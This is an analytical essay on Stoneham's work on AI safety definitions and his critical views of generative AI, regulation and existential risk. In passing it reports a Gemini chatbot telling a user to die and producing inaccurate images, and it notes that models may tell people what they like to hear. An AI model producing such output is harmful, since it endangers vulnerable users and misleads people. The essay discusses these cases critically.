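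Engineers have made some progress with narrower systems. *Engineering Psychological Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents a method for finding psychological hazards in self-driving cars by examining how the car's control actions and interactions with people could cause them, and confirms that current standards still concentrate on physical harm. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds graded "Psychological Safety Integrity Levels" to help engineers prioritise hazards, but leaves validation with car developers to future work. Cars have a definite purpose, but Habli warns that hazard analysis is much harder for general-purpose AI because its developers often avoid specifying what it is for. The chatbot in the bow-tie diagram is therefore among the hardest systems to assess.

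Some systemic harms are fairly easy to measure. An auditor can compare how often a recruitment tool rejects equally qualified men and women, and may get a clearer answer than a psychologist who asks whether a chatbot made someone sad. Damage to democracy is harder to measure. The practical objection seems to justify leaving out slow, diffuse harms, whether to a society or to a person, but it does not justify leaving out discrimination.

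The proposal by Fearnley and colleagues also covers some systemic harm indirectly, because it counts the psychological suffering of victims. They say that AI systems have wrongly denied people care, accused them of owing money and led to their arrest, and that these people presumably suffered as a result. But a woman who never learns that an algorithm unfairly refused her a loan may feel no distress, so the proposal would not cover her case.

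### Safe AI and ethical AI

Stoneham and his colleagues would treat the refused loan as a matter for ethical AI. They say safe AI deals with physical and psychological harm, while ethical AI also deals with social, moral, cultural, political and economic harms. They think that mixing the two obscures what a safety test should measure and makes it hard to discuss trade-offs between them. They also suggest that safe AI systems are a subset of ethical ones, which seems to be a slip. If safety is necessary but not sufficient for ethics, as they say in the next sentence, then ethical systems are a subset of safe ones. For example, a recruitment tool that discriminates without distressing anyone could be safe but unethical.

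Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, reject this kind of boundary. In their view, AI safety includes all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including bias, loss of privacy and human extinction. They argue that a single field covering all these harms would set its priorities by how much harm each project could prevent. Treating AI safety as engineering, they say, would push aside useful work that does not use engineering methods, such as research on whether advanced AI systems would have reasons to seek power. It would also let companies claim to be committed to safety while ignoring that work. They deny that their definition covers everything, since it leaves out questions such as who may legitimately hold power over others.

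The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they define different things. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a field of research, which can be broad. Fearnley and colleagues ask what an assessor must check before calling a particular system safe, which requires a finite list. It is less clear whether that list covers extinction. Extinction would be a physical harm, so it belongs on the list, but their objections to long timescales and speculative assumptions seem to count against including it. They mention existential risk only in passing.

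There is also some tension with Habli's own paper. Habli says that discrimination and threats to democracy matter whether they are classed as safety or ethics, and that safety assurance should account for them where they are causally relevant. He calls it counterproductive to consider safety in isolation from fairness. His view is compatible with two separate definitions, but it makes the distinction less useful in practice, since an assessor would have to consider both anyway.

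Fearnley and Habli later approached the boundary differently, borrowing the psychologist Nick Haslam's term "concept creep" for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. A concept creeps horizontally when it expands to new kinds of things, as "bullying" did when people applied it to adults at work, and vertically when it expands to milder cases, such as a single unkind act. They argue that safety has crept horizontally to include systemic injustice and existential risk, and vertically to include everyday mental wellbeing. On this account, severe trauma and burnout were part of safety from the start, whereas *Risk of What?* describes psychological harm as something safety engineers had mostly treated as marginal. Much of the earlier proposal would then be vertical creep.

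Stoneham did not write this second paper, which does not cite the first. Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the creep is good or bad overall, so the paper is not a retraction. They expect the creep to draw attention to harms that engineers used to overlook, but warn that if everything is a safety issue, the word will stop being useful. They advise researchers, practitioners and policymakers to state which harms they mean by "safety". Developers could do this in a safety case by naming the harms they considered and explaining for whom the remaining risk is acceptable.

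## What does he say in his own name about AI?

Stoneham is wary of generative AI and openly hostile to the large companies that sell it. He has set out most of his views in a January 2025 webinar and on a blog he was still writing in December 2025. His University of York profile describes the blog as "pretotyping" his research, which means testing an idea with little effort before building on it, so the posts are closer to first attempts than to finished positions. Most are undated, but the events they mention give rough dates.

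### Choosing not to use it

In the webinar, Stoneham said that "ethics" has three meanings and that he would discuss only one, making choices for which you take personal responsibility. According to UKCGE, which hosted the talk, he referred anyone who wanted a set of rules to the European Commission's guidelines. He drew from them the lessons that being responsible sometimes means not using AI at all, and that being transparent requires understanding AI's limitations as well as admitting that you used it.

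Choices of this kind are personal, but Stoneham does not think they are a matter of taste. In a 2025 post, he objects to calling ethics "subjective" and says he teaches AI engineers with a diagram of overlapping circles for what is legally, socially and ethically permissible. For example, a researcher who pastes her interview transcripts into a chatbot might wrong the people she interviewed even if she breaks no law and upsets no colleague.

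Users never see some of the problems he described in the webinar. Workers in low-income countries correct the models' mistakes for poor pay, and companies keep their energy use private. By the end of 2023, he said, the largest data centres were using two billion litres of water a day, or a glass for everyone on Earth. The comparison is right, since that is about a quarter of a litre each. But these data centres do much besides generative AI, so a researcher cannot work out from this figure how much water her own question uses.

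When Stoneham gives talks like this, someone usually objects that he ignores AI's benefits for neurodiverse researchers, who may find writing especially hard. He answers in a post that not discussing something is different from ignoring it. The objection still has some force on his own terms. If ethics concerns choices that a particular person must answer for, a dyslexic researcher who cannot otherwise finish her paper faces a different choice from a colleague who wants a free afternoon. To those who say AI makes them more productive, he quotes the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Daoist text, on a marsh pheasant that walks ten steps for each mouthful but does not want to be fed in a coop.

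### An acceptable error rate

Stoneham also discussed the incident in which Google's Gemini chatbot told a user to die, an example he and his colleagues used again in "Risk of What?". He asked what error rate would be ethically acceptable for such behaviour. One in a billion sounds rare, he said, but billions of people use Google's systems hundreds of times a day.

If two billion people each received 100 replies a day, or 200 billion in total, a fault that occurs once in a billion replies would occur about 200 times a day, or 73,000 times a year. Each user would receive 36,500 replies a year and have roughly a 1 in 27,000 chance of seeing the fault in that time. So a risk that looks small to a user looks large to anyone responsible for the whole service. If 200 companies shared the same traffic equally, each would have about one case a day and might dismiss it as a fluke, though just as many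 people would receive faulty replies.

The numbers don't determine what is acceptable, since most people would shrug off such a message but someone already suicidal might not. They do show the limits of treating ethics as a personal choice, because a user can refuse to use Gemini but only Google can change its error rate. *Responsible and Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2026 editorial by Güldenberg, Wilkens and Stoneham for a business journal, called ethics "always an individual responsibility as well as a corporate one". That description fits the Gemini case better than the webinar's definition does.

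### Likely to be true or likely to be given

In the webinar Stoneham called large language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they work out the most likely response and are still just guessing. He was more precise in a later post, "The most likely answer". He was responding to the physicist Robert McNees, probably to his remark on 9 September 2025 that a language model really answers the question "what would a reply to this look like?" (McNees 2025).

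Stoneham points out that "the most likely answer" can mean either the answer most likely to be true or the answer most likely to be given by some group of people. A person who answers in good faith tries to give the first, but Stoneham says a language model "can only ever give" the second.

This is a good description of the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* has a simple example. Some of the training text correctly gave a figure as 1,611 metres, and some gave it as 1,622. The model learned both, with a probability for each. When the experimenter set it to always choose the more probable figure, it gave the right answer. If the wrong figure had been common enough in the training text, the same setting would have produced the wrong answer.

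Later stages of training change this. Developers now give a model problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or code. The model makes many attempts, the program marks them, and the training makes the successful kinds of attempt more probable. This rewards a correct answer that nobody has written down before over a popular mistake. Stoneham's webinar included a cruder example of later training overriding the data. In 2024, when someone asked Gemini for a picture of a German soldier of 1943, it produced what a journalist called "racially diverse Nazis". Stoneham traced this to the training process, in which people adjust a model to embed diversity. The pictures were neither accurate nor typical of existing pictures of German soldiers.

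Mathematics is a harder test for Stoneham's claim that a model can only ever give the answer people are most likely to give, rather than the answer most likely to be true. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in a single attempt, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts, and AI systems have since proved other open results in a form that a computer can check line by line. Nobody had given these answers before, so they were not the answers people were most likely to give. Stoneham could reply that the model predicts what an excellent mathematician would write. But an excellent mathematician mostly writes what is true, so for such questions the two kinds of answer would nearly coincide. His claim is therefore either false or much less worrying than it sounds.

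The distinction still holds, because most questions have no automatic checker, and on those a model may still repeat what people commonly say or like to hear. A correct proof also doesn't show that the model was trying to be truthful, as Stoneham says a person acting in good faith does. Anyone relying on the proof can trust the checker without trusting the model.

### Intelligence and giving reasons

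In an earlier post, "Artificial what? Intelligence as reason-giving vs problem-solving", probably from 2024 or early 2025, Stoneham says that philosophers agree on little but widely accept, without often saying so, that the ability to solve problems is not the same as intelligence. He quotes a definition of intelligence as the ability to "attain goals in the face of obstacles" and calls it "simply false". The definition comes from the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, and Steven Pinker made it popular in 1997. The title suggests that Stoneham would instead define intelligence as the ability to give reasons.

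A traditional chess program shows why this is appealing. It can beat any human player but cannot explain to a beginner why a move was good, and many people would hesitate to call it intelligent.

Psychologists often use the word "intelligence" differently. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann (2020) quote a 1937 book on aptitude testing that defines it as an organism's ability to solve new problems. They also quote a letter by 52 intelligence researchers, who included reasoning, planning and solving problems in what intelligence involves. Stoneham was speaking of philosophers, so these definitions do not directly contradict him. The letter does suggest that he need not choose, since one general ability might cover both.

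The proofs of 2026 make it harder to draw a sharp contrast between solving problems and giving reasons, because in mathematics a person solves a problem by giving reasons. Settling an open question takes a proof, which is a chain of reasons in which each step follows from the ones before. In a speech published by the University of Oxford (2026), the speaker recalled that early researchers hoped to build AI from the theory of valid inference, but said that AI has since become independent of such "mathematics of justification". This makes it more surprising that systems not built from rules of inference now produce arguments that satisfy those rules exactly. If intelligence is the ability to give good reasons, these systems have some of it, at least in mathematics.

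Stoneham could still say that these are not the system's own reasons. A student who copies out a valid proof gives good reasons for the theorem, but they are not why she believes it. A model that proves an open problem cannot have copied the proof, though the steps it writes down may still differ from the process that produced them. In "On 'Reasoning' AI Systems", written when such models were new, Stoneham grants that the steps they write look very similar to a person's at their best, but he keeps the word "reasoning" in quotation marks. In July 2026, Quanta Magazine still considered the science far from settled. But Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* notes that we know very little about how human brains reason either, so not knowing the mechanism cannot be enough to deny that a machine reasons.

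People who give reasons are accountable for them. If a doctor explains why she refused a treatment, her patient can hold her to that explanation and expect her to decide similar cases the same way. Stoneham meant something close to this accountability when he spoke of ethics in the webinar, and a machine-checked proof is not evidence for or against it.

Some of his criticism would apply however capable AI became. In late 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, was amazed that people could talk fluently to a "super smart AI" and be unimpressed. Stoneham replied that he was underwhelmed by Suleyman, and accused him of confusing human flourishing with economic prosperity in his manifesto for a "humanist superintelligence".

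### Regulation and organised users

Stoneham thinks governments regulate the big technology companies too late and too locally, and then struggle to enforce their rules. He says so in one of the blog's earlier posts, probably from 2024, about Jamie Susskind's *The Digital Republic*, which he read as the best example of the opposing view. In a 2022 interview with Bristol Ideas, Susskind discussed the book as a response to the problem of controlling the technology giants and protecting democracy.

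Stoneham wants to supplement regulation by educating and organising consumers, or "digital citizens", much as the workers' movements of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries organised labour. He uses the term "regulo-solutionism", adapted from a phrase of the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, for the belief that complex social problems have neat solutions if governments choose the right policies. In "10 billion tiny scratches" he calls regulation the lazy solution, which people turn to because no individual is strong enough to hurt such large companies. The title suggests that he would prefer a great many users to do a little damage each.

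There is evidence for all three of his complaints. A committee of the British parliament concluded on 14 September 2026 that the country needed an AI bill to protect human rights. The deadline for the government's response then passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Large companies can also play one country against another. A witness told Canada's parliament, in testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, that technology giants threaten to leave whole markets to avoid meaningful regulation. The witness also cited a whistleblower's claim that Meta had blocked links to Australian government sites as a negotiating tactic while Australia debated a law on payments for news.

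Defenders of regulation can answer much of this. Pluralistic's *How to design a tech regulation* accepts that good technology policy is hard to make but denies that the speed of technology is the reason. One remedy for late regulation is a permanent specialist regulator, so that parliaments need not amend every law separately. Brookings' *Time for a new digital regulatory authority* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supports one. His support is only partly reassuring, because companies may back mild rules to head off stricter ones, as the AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI* warns. Enforcement sometimes works, but slowly. Google lost three monopoly cases within eighteen months, according to the technology news site LWN, but by then it had long dominated internet search.

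Stoneham's own field gives another reason to favour regulation. Nuclear operators write safety cases largely because a regulator can refuse them a licence, and companies would have less reason to do the same for AI if nobody could stop them selling an unsafe product. Güldenberg and colleagues give some evidence for this in the March 2026 editorial. They write that AI is "rushing ahead of both hard and soft regulation", and summarise a study of the AI ethics guidelines of Germany's forty largest listed companies. Only a minority applied ethical standards at a high level where the law did not require it.

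The comparison with workers' movements also supports regulation more than Stoneham's tone suggests. Those movements won shorter hours and safer factories partly by getting parliaments to pass laws. Workers could also stop production at once by striking, whereas someone who leaves a social network loses touch with her friends and barely affects the company. Francesca Bria, who campaigns for public alternatives to Big Tech, argues that civil society cannot succeed without the support of trade unions, parties and democratic governments. In a call to tax the companies and build alternatives, she also said that regulation "has never been enough". This seems the best version of Stoneham's position, because it gives organised users something to demand.

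In December 2025 Stoneham attended a Digital Ethics Summit held by techUK, the trade body for British technology companies. He found the early sessions on assurance interesting but the day as a whole "odd and unsettling" because of how its mood changed. techUK's *Summit Round-Up* (2025) records a call to move from a focus on risk towards "bold, optimistic thinking" and to challenge "overly conservative mindsets". That may be what disturbed him, though this is a guess.

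### Consent and coping

A more abstract interest lies behind these practical complaints. Stoneham says on his University of York profile that he works on anarchist theories of political legitimacy and how they might change the options in ethical theory. A legitimate state has a right to rule, so its citizens ought to obey it even if they don't fear punishment. Philosophical anarchists deny that existing states have this right, often because hardly anybody has agreed to be ruled. They need not want to abolish the police, and they can obey a good law because it is good rather than because the state made it.

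In "Consent to be governed", Stoneham begins by noting that states claim every square centimetre of land, and that only a handful of the world's eight billion people could realistically live at sea instead. This bears on John Locke's argument that people tacitly consent to a government by staying in its territory. David Hume replied that, by the same reasoning, a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority, although he can leave only by jumping into the ocean. Stoneham's point about the sea suggests that he agrees with Hume, at least on whether staying amounts to consent.

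The same doubt applies to people who click "I agree" because they need an account for work or school. But this kind of anarchism does not rule out regulating the companies that require the click. In a post on Ingrid Robeyns's book *Limitarianism*, Stoneham agrees that some fortunes are large enough to harm society and that governments may justifiably prevent them. If a government may cap a billionaire's wealth because it harms society, it may restrict his company for the same reason. Stoneham's objection to relying on regulation must therefore be about its practical failings.

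Stoneham is still developing his moral theory, which he describes as "non-perfectionist". He says he may call it "An ethics of coping", or, less politely, a question about how to cope with all this and not become a bad person. In philosophy, perfectionism usually means the view that a good life consists in developing human excellences, while in ordinary speech it means never settling for less than the best. The second title suggests that he has at least the ordinary sense in mind. Such an ethics might suit a researcher whose university has built AI into its software, since she cannot avoid AI entirely but can still refuse some uses of it. Stoneham has not yet published the theory, so this application is only a possibility.

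He also has a chapter called "The Reality of Digital States", which University of York records list as accepted in February 2025. "States" could mean governments or the internal conditions of a computer, so his argument isn't clear from the title.

### Existential risk

Stoneham gave two talks on AI and existential risk in May 2026. The University of York lists the first, an 18 May lecture called "Existential Risk as an Ethical Problem", among his activities. On 21 May he spoke to an internal ethics group at Lloyds Banking Group, according to the university's *Data & AI Ethics Guild Webinar on Existential Risk*. The university does not summarise his argument in either talk, so it is unclear whether he thinks the danger is serious or exaggerated. His colleague Habli hopes people will tire of the subject, but Stoneham may not share that view. On 8 June SAINTS held a public discussion of whether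 catastrophic AI risks should be an international research priority, but York Festival of Ideas' *Beyond the Matrix* does not list the speakers.
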